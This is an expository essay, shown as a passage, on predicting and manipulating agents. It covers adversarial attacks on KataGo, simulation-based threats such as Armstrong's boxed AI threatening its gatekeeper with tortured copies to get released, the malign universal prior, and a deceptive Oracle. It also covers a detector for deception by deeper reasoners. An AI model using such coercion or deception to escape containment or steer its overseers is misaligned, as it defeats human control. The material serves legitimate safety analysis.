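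The disagreement probably arises because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and for rules that reacted to each participant. The pattern rule was in the second track, and its two versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, about five points more than the best fixed schedule. The best rule moved people about 20 points away from an even split, and a fixed schedule based only on a rough understanding of people in general could produce roughly 15 of those points. The other five may not all come from reacting to the individual, because the schedules differed in other ways too.

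The manipulation also cost its victims little money. People under the pattern rule earned about 25 rewards, about as many as they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly earned 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference of about three cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that such control may weaken outside the laboratory, but they also think a better-tuned rule could have a stronger effect.

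People differ considerably in how susceptible they are to manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small recurrent networks to choices in the two-option and key-pressing tasks, and looked at where a person's preference would settle if one option kept going unrewarded. Under adversarial rewards this preference changed sign, from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, so missing a reward no longer shifted people's preferences in the usual direction. They suggest watching for shifts like this as a sign that somebody is manipulating the rewards. In their study, 36% of people resisted, mostly those who had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. Preferences measured before the manipulation correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people.

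### Predicting people across many tasks

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a new model for each task, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, for any experiment that can be written out in words (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads the instructions and what a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

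Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
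|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the psychologists' models. Forecasts like that would be useful to the seller, but they would still miss much of each person's behaviour. On logical reasoning, Centaur gave the real choice a probability of only 19%. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model to all the training participants together, whereas researchers normally fit such models to one person at a time.

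Someone planning a manipulation needs to predict a whole sequence of choices, not just the next one. Dezfouli's adversary learned by playing whole sessions against its model of people, and a model that forecasts the next choice well can still simulate a whole session badly. Suppose a person switches options once in a hundred turns, when the first option stops giving rewards. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on nearly every turn, but it will never switch when it simulates a session on its own.

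Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found something similar in Centaur. They had it play three tasks on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In one, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through, and in some runs Centaur kept choosing it. Unmodified Llama adapted more as expected, although it was worse at predicting people's next choice. In a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on, Centaur made many more errors than people do when the hidden rule changed.

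The remaining task gives people either one or six free choices between two options, and people explore more with six. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, didn't show this difference. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of test on this task and reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and scored about the same (54.1 points against people's 52.8). They compared overall scores and a measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices from turn to turn. Namazova and colleagues' test is more relevant here because a manipulator who plans several turns ahead depends on the turn-by-turn pattern.

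Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what information Centaur uses by removing the instructions from the four tasks on which it does best, or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did worse than before but still beat the psychologists' models on all four. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices, and doesn't really understand the instructions.

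That is a serious fault in a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system produces them as people do. The fault may not matter to a predictor that only wants to win a bet, since a habit of alternating is as useful a clue as any other. It does matter if the predictor plans to put the person in a situation where the old habits no longer apply.

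### Beating superhuman Go programs

Programs are easier to study than people because an attacker can make the same one play any number of games, and it doesn't get tired or suspicious. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attackers could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights. They trained an adversary that used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does.

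The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by letting KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save, and loses all of it. A stronger player can still lose if its opponent can steer the game towards a kind of position that the stronger player misjudges.

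The attack could still beat KataGo even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Once the weakness was known, exploiting it didn't always require a predictor. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an earlier adversary, once retrained, won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks. Another retrained adversary then beat the May 2024 version 56% of the time, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions a move. These adversaries still used rings, with different shapes inside them that a human player could handle easily.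 The paper also reports that newly trained adversaries beat a system trained through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and one that used a different kind of network.

The lower win rates suggest that the defences made attacks harder to find. But each defence taught KataGo about particular examples, and the attacker could then look for new ones. Habryka describes a similar search, on a model of the weaker agent, in *Diagonalization*. The Go attackers searched against a fixed version of KataGo and found one reliable weakness. They didn't need to foresee every move, and their win rate was only 56%.

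### What past behaviour leaves open

An observer who has only a record of past games can't do this kind of search. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what such an observer could predict with unlimited data. They make the generous assumptions that the agent always picks what it expects to be best, that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the familiar setting.

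Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to cure as many patients as possible. The records show how well each treatment works for patients with different blood pressure.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure at level 1 | 40% | half | all |
| Blood pressure at level 0 | 60% | one third | one third |

Now suppose that everyone also takes a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The records don't establish that the AI will choose B, though that may seem obvious. Out of 100 patients, 40 would have been at level 1 anyway, and B cures all 40 of these while A cures 20. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond at level 1, and whatever kept them at level 0 may also affect their response. Everything the AI has done is consistent with either of two beliefs about these 60. If it believes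 that B would cure all of them and A none, it expects B to cure 100 patients and A 20. If it believes the reverse, it expects A to cure 80 and B 40.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. They prove exactly when each is possible after a change like the second drug. Here, the observer can rule out A only if B's known lead is bigger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. If p is the share already at level 1 and the cure rates there stay the same, that means 0.5p > 1 − p, or p above two thirds. The more often a situation has already arisen by itself, the better past behaviour predicts what the agent will do when someone creates it deliberately.

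Bellot and colleagues prove that when an agent learns only that its surroundings have changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any option from its past behaviour, however much of it they have seen. Information about the new setting can help, but may not help enough. If the AI moves to a hospital where 90% of patients are at level 1, and both it and the observer know this figure, the researchers' method still can't rule out either treatment. The method is cautious, so the AI's choice might be predictable even though the method fails to show it.

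Prediction is harder without the generous assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar setting may be off by up to 0.1 (on a standard measure of distance between probabilities), it could prefer A by as many as 55 patients in 100 after everyone takes the second drug, up from 40. The AI may also have learned to pursue a substitute for the real goal. If nothing ties that substitute to the outcomes the observer can see, the observer can't use the records to predict which treatment the AI will prefer. Watching the AI in several settings, especially ones where somebody has deliberately changed the relevant conditions, narrows the possibilities again.

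These limits matter little to the seller of the boxes, because she offers the same choice repeatedly and her records already cover the situation she cares about. They matter more to a predictor that has watched an agent only in ordinary life and wants to know how it will respond to a new kind of threat or bet. However clever the predictor is, it can't get the answer from a longer record of ordinary behaviour. It needs to know how the agent works inside, or to test the agent or a copy of it in the new situation.

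## Simulated environments and manipulated beliefs

A predictor that wants to know how an agent would react to a new threat can run a copy of the agent and threaten the copy. If the copy has the agent's memories and sees what the agent would see, an agent that hears a threat can't rule out that it is the copy. A predictor that runs many copies, or is just the kind of predictor that would, might exploit this doubt to change the beliefs of an agent it has never contacted.

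### Hacking the probable environment

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking" in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. He credits Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with noticing the problem, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version.

An AI might be designed to do what its programmers really want, treating keystrokes as evidence about the people who typed them and trying to please those people. Suppose a superintelligence in a distant galaxy runs a million copies of this AI and gives each one the same keystrokes the original receives. In the copies' world, the keystrokes come from whatever the superintelligence has put there. If the AI decides it is probably a copy, it will also decide that its programmers are probably the superintelligence's creations. It will still try to please its programmers, as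 its designers intended, but it will be wrong about who they are.

An AI is vulnerable to this attack if it meets three conditions. It must reason about what causes its sensory data, including the possibility that it is running on somebody else's computer. It must believe that distant superintelligences care what happens in its part of the universe and follow a decision theory like FDT, choosing as if their choice also determined what other minds predict about them. And its goals must depend on things it can only infer, such as its programmers' wishes, so that changing its beliefs can change what it tries to do.

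The AI is manipulated by working out what a superintelligence would do and believing the answer, so the superintelligence never has to send a signal. Yudkowsky points out that the superintelligence would prefer the AI to expect copies of itself that don't exist, since those take no computing power. If the AI reasons well enough to detect this, the attack works only if the superintelligence really runs the copies. The superintelligence might still find that worthwhile, because it would use only some computing power and could gain everything the AI might one day control. Here the weaker party does the predicting, and it has to predict only one thing about the stronger party. An AI that never thinks about distant minds is not vulnerable to this attack, however many copies of it they run.

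### The chance of being a copy

Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability q that somebody is running N copies of it, and that otherwise only the original exists. Under the self-indication rule, its chance of being a copy is the expected number of copies divided by the expected number of observers in its position, or qN/(qN + 1). Under the self-sampling rule, the probability that the copies exist stays at q, because the agent would be having its present experiences either way. If the copies do exist, the agent is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 observers, so its overall chance of being a copy is qN/(N + 1).

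If q is 0.001, the two rules give these results.

| Copies, if there are any | Chance of being a copy (self-indication) | Chance of being a copy (self-sampling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With a million copies, an agent using self-indication is almost sure that it is a copy, while one using self-sampling is almost sure that it isn't. If the agent uses self-indication, a manipulator can make up for an implausible story by adding more copies. If it uses self-sampling, extra copies soon stop helping, and the manipulator has to make the story more believable.

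Cooper and colleagues call the rules Thirding and Halfing, after the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In the puzzle, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. Thirders think she should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, and halfers think one half. Philosophers still disagree, so a designer who builds either rule into an agent is taking a side.

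Both rules give N/(N + 1) when the copies certainly exist, because q is then 1. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*, considers a villain whose enemies tell him that they have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is himself or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. The conclusion makes Elga uneasy. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making hundreds of duplicates and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrendered. His enemies could then make thousands more, and the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

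Some philosophers reject the equal split. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the probability of heads is one half, but someone who has no idea which of two people they are may have no grounds for assigning any particular probability. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find Elga's argument circular, because one of its steps is justified only for someone who already accepts the equal split. These objections would let Dr. Evil refuse to say "50%", but to ignore the threat he needs a reason to be confident that he is the original, and they don't give him one.

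It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat as an exact copy anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, even a prediction in somebody's mind. Copies would then take little computing to make, and any accurate predictor would create some. If only conscious duplicates count, the manipulator needs much more computing to make them.

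### The boxed AI

In a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, the manipulator is in the same room as its victim. An AI on a sealed computer tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Every copy will relive Dave's last five minutes exactly, and the torture will start only if the copy refuses to release the AI. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he's outside the box. The LessWrong wiki page *AI Boxing* lists this among the more speculative ways for an AI to get out, after simpler ones such as promising enormous wealth to whoever releases it.

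A copy of Dave can't release the real AI, so only the original's choice matters to the outside world. Let the torture of one copy count as 1 unit of harm and the release of the AI as W units. If Dave believes the threat, his chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1). Refusing then has an expected harm of N/(N + 1), and giving in has an expected harm of W/(N + 1), so he should refuse if W is greater than N. If he thinks releasing the AI would be a billion times as bad as torturing one copy, the threat of a few million copies shouldn't persuade him to release it. But the AI chooses N and can always claim a larger number. And if Dave cares mainly about himself, W is small, and a handful of copies may be enough to make him give in.

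Dave has good reasons to doubt the threat. The AI would have to reconstruct his mind from a typed conversation and have the computing power to run it millions of times. If it could do this, it could also try arguments on the copies until it found one that worked, as in Habryka's *Diagonalization*, and would not need to threaten him. So the threat is more likely to come from an AI that is bluffing. If the threat is real, switching the computer off may not protect Dave, because the AI could have run the copies before it spoke. Being someone who would obviously switch it off does help, because an AI that can predict him then gains nothing by making the threat.

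### Agents inside the universal prior

Dave worries about copies because the AI mentions them, but Christiano argued in 2016 that one idealised method of prediction would come under the influence of simulators even if nobody mentioned them. The method uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which assigns a probability to any string of data. It gives each computer program that would print the string a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and adds up the weights. To predict what follows 0101, it compares the total weight of programs that print 01010 with the total for 01011. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but a longer running time doesn't reduce it.

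*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expands Christiano's argument. Suppose somebody uses the prior to predict what a camera will record and bases an important decision on the prediction.

The first premise is that some short programs contain agents. Conway's Game of Life, a set of simple rules for cells on a grid, fits into a few bytes and produces complex patterns. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to describe a universe that evolves intelligent life and a rule for reading data from it, and that any program matching everything known at the time of an important decision would be at least a million bytes long. The description of the universe would then be a small part of such a program.

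The second premise is that some of these agents would want to influence the prior. They could discover that their universe is a short program and that whatever they write in some easily described place influences the predictions of people in other universes. If those people act on the predictions, the agents can gain resources they could never reach physically.

The agents must also predict well, because a program is ruled out as soon as its output fails to match the data. They would therefore reproduce the camera's record faithfully until the important decision, then output whatever would lead to the decision they want. Some object that a program that predicts honestly and then switches must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replies that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the agents inside it come up with the plan themselves.

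Finally, the agents must do better than honest programs. An honest program might simulate our universe and then pick out one camera from everything in it, which takes many bits. The agents can concentrate on cameras whose users rely on the prior and have something important to decide. Xu roughly guesses that they can ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Together these restrictions would save about 30 to 40 bits, multiplying the agents' weight by between a billion and a trillion.

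Groups of agents with different aims might cancel out each other's efforts if there are many of them. Xu thinks the simplest group would probably dominate, because a program's weight falls steeply with its length. A hundred equally simple groups could also agree that each will act with a probability of 1%. This would divide the weight of each group's program by a hundred, which is equivalent to making the program about 7 bits longer.

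Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the agents can't know where to write. They can study the laws of their universe, but not the rule that turns part of it into output. In Cohen's example, the rule has 80 parts with three possible settings each, and the agents can't infer any of the settings from what they observe. Intelligence therefore doesn't help them choose among the 3^80 (about 10^38) possible rules. Christiano replies that the agents can ignore the rules nobody could control and influence many of the others at once, for instance with star-sized patterns of matter or bursts of unprecedented energy. An honest program also needs a rule that finds one particular camera on Earth, and he thinks a rule that finds something built to stand out would be simpler. He concedes that the camera has an advantage because it comes earlier in history,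 when there is less else to find.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't simulate anybody who uses it. They can only simulate people who use some practical substitute. That substitute would favour fast programs, because its users don't want to wait for a program to simulate an entire universe, and so it would give little weight to the agents' own slow universe. On this view, the agents can't work out how to use their influence over the universal prior, and they have no influence over the practical methods that they can work out. One reply is that rough knowledge may be enough. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess what will win its trust without having a copy of the government to experiment on. nostalgebraist answers that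 the agents and the method they are trying to influence would each contain the other, and that a small error can then change the whole outcome.

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for another reason. If the universal prior is the right way to weigh evidence, and it gives significant weight to simulators, then perhaps we should too, and there is no attack. Wyeth partly gave this up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), because the prior does not treat the predictor as part of the world. It considers only programs that print the predictor's data, so a program needs extra code to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors rather than the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only important decision-makers needs less code for this, so the prior gives it more weight than we would, since we don't find it surprising that we see through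 human eyes.

Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's comparison of the two explanations. A program for the real planet needs laws of physics, starting conditions and directions to the planet. A program for a simulated planet can use the same laws, with the simulators' starting conditions and directions to the simulation. The programs might be about equally long, so if the simulators run a trillion simulations, the simulated versions far outweigh the real one. Wyeth replies that a manipulated simulation must also specify when the simulators step in. Short programs can single out only a limited number of moments, so such moments eventually become rare. As they pass without incident, the predictor should grow more confident that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, though this could take many years. The simulators' universe must also be simple, produce life fairly early, and have enormous computing power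 and inhabitants who care about other universes. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

That verdict on the universal prior seems fair, since the argument rests on guesses about bits that nobody knows how to check. But the same weakness could appear in more ordinary systems. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells a similar story about an honest AI, the Oracle, that answers questions about the future. Humans are deciding whether to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its unfair demands, and they ask the Oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years later. They would almost certainly win the war. But the Oracle reasons that this situation occurs once in reality and perhaps millions of times in simulations that take little compute,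 so it is probably in a simulation. It also guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would therefore show it a satisfied president if it advised surrender and an unhappy one if it advised war. It honestly predicts that surrender will get approval, and the humans give up their planets.

### When the doubt helps

The possibility of being a simulation can also lead an agent to a better choice. In Newcomb's problem, it leads a CDT follower who cares what the real player wins to take one box. Cooper and colleagues consider a less reliable predictor, which tosses a coin, simulates the player on tails, and on heads decides at random whether to fill the box. It is right 75% of the time. The player's chance of being the simulation is 1/3 under the self-indication rule, which makes one-boxing worth about $332,667 more than two-boxing, and 1/4 under self-sampling,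 which makes it worth $249,250 more.

Self-indication and self-sampling lead to different choices when the predictor seldom simulates anyone. If it does so with probability q and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is (1 + q)/2. With self-indication, a CDT follower switches to one box when q passes 0.001, an accuracy of 0.5005, as do EDT and UDT followers. With self-sampling, the CDT follower switches only when q reaches about 0.002, and so takes both boxes in some cases where planning ahead would favour one. Cooper and colleagues rely on self-indication to reconcile CDT with planning ahead. Self-indication therefore helps an agent choose well when it may really be simulated, but it also makes the agent easier to threaten with copies that don't exist.

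A weaker party might use simulations to influence a stronger one. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a plan for a future in which humans have built a safe superintelligence and settled much of the universe. They would run many simulations of societies like ours at the moment when a dangerous AI takes over. An AI that left the simulated humans alive and free, and altered itself so that it could never harm them, would receive ten real planets, while one that refused could expect at most a server to run on.

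Now suppose an AI takes over in our own world and wants as many planets as possible. If it spares us, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. It should spare us if its probability p of being in a simulation satisfies 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11. Humans today couldn't fool it with a simulation of their own, but it can't be sure what their descendants could do. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin proposes leaving messages for such an AI to find, some of which would make it unsure what kind of reality it lives in.

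The AI researcher Nate Soares thinks the AI has no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans, and that humanity's fate may already be almost settled. If survival depended on 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only about one branch of the future in 4 × 10^22 would contain survivors, and they could hardly secure a single star for humans in the other branches. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and says that what matters may be humanity's chances 200 years ago, before anything was settled. Matolcsi also thinks humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason as anyone else to simulate this period. The weak point is p, which depends on a disputed rule for counting copies and on whether other simulators would reward the opposite behaviour more.

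The plan also requires the survivors to give up more than one planet for each Earth they save. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximise the total good in the universe, but would make the trade anyway so that people and their children in less lucky worlds could live.

### Trying to tell from inside

Matolcsi's plan gives no reward to an AI that starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself to spare the humans, because a much smarter AI might be able to tell. But no test can work against a perfect simulation. An agent runs any test on its inputs and memories, and a perfect copy has the same inputs and memories, so if the original concludes that it is real, every copy does too.

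Elga contrasts Dr. Evil's situation with ordinary scepticism, in which someone who wonders whether a demon is deceiving them can dismiss the idea as far-fetched. Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists, so further facts about the world won't help him unless they show which of the two he is.

An imperfect simulation may have faults that reveal it, but an agent that finds none learns only a little. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the agent being a simulated copy, and nine in ten simulations would have shown a fault by now. If the agent has seen none, the odds fall to 100 to 1, and it should still be about 99% sure that it is a copy. A simulator that can edit the agent's memory can also erase the memory of any fault the agent notices.

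An agent could get better evidence by testing the scale of its world, for example by exploring distant galaxies or running enormous computations. Success would count against simulators who lack the resources for such a large world, and Matolcsi expects an AI to become more confident that it is in reality as it spreads through the universe. But success would never rule out simulators with more resources. Examining the laws of physics wouldn't always help either. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could, if necessary, use real planets and secretly monitor them with tiny robots. Surviving a crucial decision is also weak evidence. Wei Dai notes that simulators could stop each altered simulation soon afterwards and start another from the real, unaltered history. An agent can sometimes discover that it is in a simulation, for example if the simulators appear and congratulate it, but it can never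 verify that it isn't.

### Defences that don't require certainty

The most direct defence is to build an AI that never thinks about distant minds. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends this for any AI that isn't meant to act entirely on its own judgement, since no known task requires such an AI to think about alien superintelligences. A detailed enough model of a hostile mind might also escape the part of the AI running it, or blackmail the AI from inside. If the AI models a whole civilisation, it might create conscious beings and harm them.

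The drawback of the ban is that a curious AI would naturally come across the subject, for example when asking why we have seen no aliens. Its designers would have to block that line of thought without blocking useful ones, and nobody has defined precisely which hypotheses involve a simulator. One commenter on Arbital's page doubts that the effort is worthwhile, because such a powerful system will be thinking about how to think anyway and will need to judge for itself which thoughts are safe. The reply is that the danger is greatest for an AI that deliberately uses only part of its power, if it contains a smaller, hostile mind that doesn't hold back. The ban would also remove a possible reason for an AI to spare humanity, which is the hope that it is in a simulation and will be rewarded with ten planets.

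Another defence is to give the AI goals that don't depend on hidden causes. Yudkowsky warns against designs in which a false belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe, and wants some check that works through a direct sensory event. If an AI must stop whenever it receives a certain signal, its programmers can stop it by sending the signal, whatever the AI believes about who sent it. This works for signals the AI has already received but not for forecasts of future ones, as the Oracle shows. The humans asked it only about something observable, the president's approval, but in a simulation the simulators decide what it will observe.

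Designers could also change the prior. A "speed prior" gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which would penalise any program that has to evolve a civilisation before it predicts anything. Xu reports an objection from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that a fast program can find and run a second program that isn't chosen for speed, which could then do the manipulating. Alternatively, designers could make the choice of prior depend on precise details of history, which simulators in other universes would need a lot of computation to reproduce. If the simulators couldn't tell which prior we would use, they would lose most of the advantage that Xu estimates at 30 to 40 bits. This fails against simulators with enough computing power to reproduce the history.

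An agent can also accept that it is probably a copy and act as if it isn't. Matolcsi recommends weighing each possibility by how much the choice would matter if it were true. Suppose the odds of being a copy are 1,000 to 1, but a decision matters a billion times more in reality than in a short simulation. Reality then counts a million times as much in the decision. An agent that reliably acts this way also gives simulators less reason to simulate it. But simulators can raise the stakes inside the simulation by offering real rewards, as Matolcsi's own plan does with its offer of ten real planets. To influence an agent that weighs by stakes, they have to offer or threaten something large enough to compete with what is at stake outside.

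The policy also assumes that the agent already knows what it values. An AI that is still learning its values from people has to decide whose values to learn, and a simulator can manipulate that decision. If the AI concludes that the figures at the keyboard are imitations whose wishes differ from those of real people, it may learn the imitations' wishes instead. It could then pursue the simulator's goals even while weighing every later decision by its importance in the real world.

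## How a weaker reasoner can detect deception and check claims

No agent can detect a perfect simulation from inside, but most manipulators have to act where their victim can watch them. The victim can compare what it sees with what it expected. When it can't evaluate a claim, it may also be able to ask questions that only a truthful answerer could reliably get right. Neither method requires it to work out the manipulator's plan.

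### Why a shallow reasoner can't model a deeper one

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, number agents' depths of mentalising from −1 upwards. A level −1 agent treats other agents' actions as part of its environment, like the weather. An agent at each higher level assumes that others are one level below it. A level 0 agent infers what others want from their actions. A level 1 agent assumes that others are making such inferences about it, so it can also work out what they believe about it and how its own actions will change those beliefs.

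A level 1 agent can't model a level 2 opponent. The opponent's plan depends on a complete model of a level 1 agent, including what that agent is about to conclude about its opponent, so the level 1 agent would have to predict its own conclusion before reaching it. Alon and colleagues trace this restriction to the paradoxes of self-reference. The agent could think harder and become a level 2 agent, but then it couldn't model a level 3 opponent, and each extra level takes more computation.

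### Passing for a random player

Alon and colleagues simulated a 12-round ultimatum game to see what a deeper player can do with this advantage. Each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three kinds of level −1 sender. One makes random offers, one wants to keep at least 0.1 of each unit, and one wants to keep at least 0.5. The last two, called "threshold" senders, open with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses, until they reach their limit. The receiver can usually tell from the first few offers which kind it faces. It refuses a threshold sender's offers until they stop improving. It accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing wouldn't affect the next one.

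A level 1 sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

The receiver doesn't notice the deception because a random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, so any particular run of offers is as likely as any other. Bayes' rule compares the explanations the receiver already has, but doesn't test whether the best of them is any good. The receiver never calculates that a random sender would follow its opening offer with eleven offers of 0.2 or less only about once in 1.6 million games.

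Alon and colleagues set four conditions for calling a policy deceptive:

- It pays the deceiver at least as well as any other policy would.
- For some stretch of the game, the victim thinks a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one.
- This false belief makes the victim act in a way that is worse for it, and better for the deceiver, than if it had seen through the trick.
- The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim can't recognise what is happening.

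The last condition seems too strict for a general definition, since a car dealer who knows about a faulty gearbox can deceive a buyer who reasons just as deeply, but it does pick out the hardest case for the victim. The third condition is hard to apply in practice, because a victim that could calculate how much it lost to the trick would already have seen through the trick. Alon and colleagues therefore use the difference between what the victim earned and what it expected to earn, which the victim can measure.

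### Noticing that no explanation fits

Their detector uses this difference along with a check on the sender's behaviour. For each kind of sender it knows about, the receiver simulates 200 games alongside the real one, adding a round to each as the real game goes on. After every round it makes two comparisons.

One test compares the real offers with the simulated ones. The receiver compresses each sequence with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. If the real sequence shrinks by an unusual amount for a given kind of sender, that kind fails the test. In games where a player's moves don't depend on what happened earlier, a simpler version compares how often each move occurs with how often it should.

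The other test compares the receiver's total earnings so far with its totals in the simulated games. A setting called ω determines how unusual the real total must be for a kind of sender to fail. At 0.1, a kind of sender passes if the real total lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated ones, and at 0.3 it must lie between the 30th and 70th. A similar setting, δ, governs the behaviour test. Once a kind of sender fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game, because Alon and colleagues assume that senders can't change type during a game.

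As long as at least one kind of sender passes, the receiver plays as before. If none does, it knows it faces something outside its model and stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game it then refuses every remaining offer, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger. This hurts the receiver too, but a sender that can simulate the receiver knows in advance that setting off the alarm will end its own income.

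With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the detector cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the receiver didn't always earn more. Alon and colleagues compare its earnings with the 0.1 a round that a deceived receiver accepts. Against a deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.1, the receiver earned more than this at most settings, and twice as much at the best one. Against a deceiver that wants to keep at least half, it earned more than 0.1 only when δ and ω were both at their loosest. At the other settings, the sender soon set off the alarm and both players earned nothing from then on, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because both earned less.

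The detector works better when the victim has a safe policy to fall back on, as in the researchers' other game, which is zero-sum. That game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random. The row player (Row) knows which table it is, but the column player (Column) doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. Each number in the tables is the amount Column pays Row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
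|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Row plays Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Row plays Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Row plays Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Row plays Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level −1 Row assumes that Column picks at random, so it plays Top in Game 1, where Top averages 2 points and Bottom averages 2/3. In Game 2 it plays Bottom. A level 0 Column infers the game from Row's move and picks the column where it loses nothing. A level 1 Row in Game 1 therefore opens with Bottom. Column takes this as a sign of Game 2, plays Left and loses 4 points. Row finishes about 7 points ahead on average.

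A level 2 Column recognises Row's bluff and exploits it by playing Right against Bottom, which wins Column 2 a round. The level 1 Row can't explain this and attributes it to chance. If Row has the detector, however, it notices that no level 0 Column would play this way. It then stops trying to understand Column and switches to the row with the best worst case, which in Game 1 is Top. Column's best reply is Middle, and both get 0.

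### Deceivers that know about the detector

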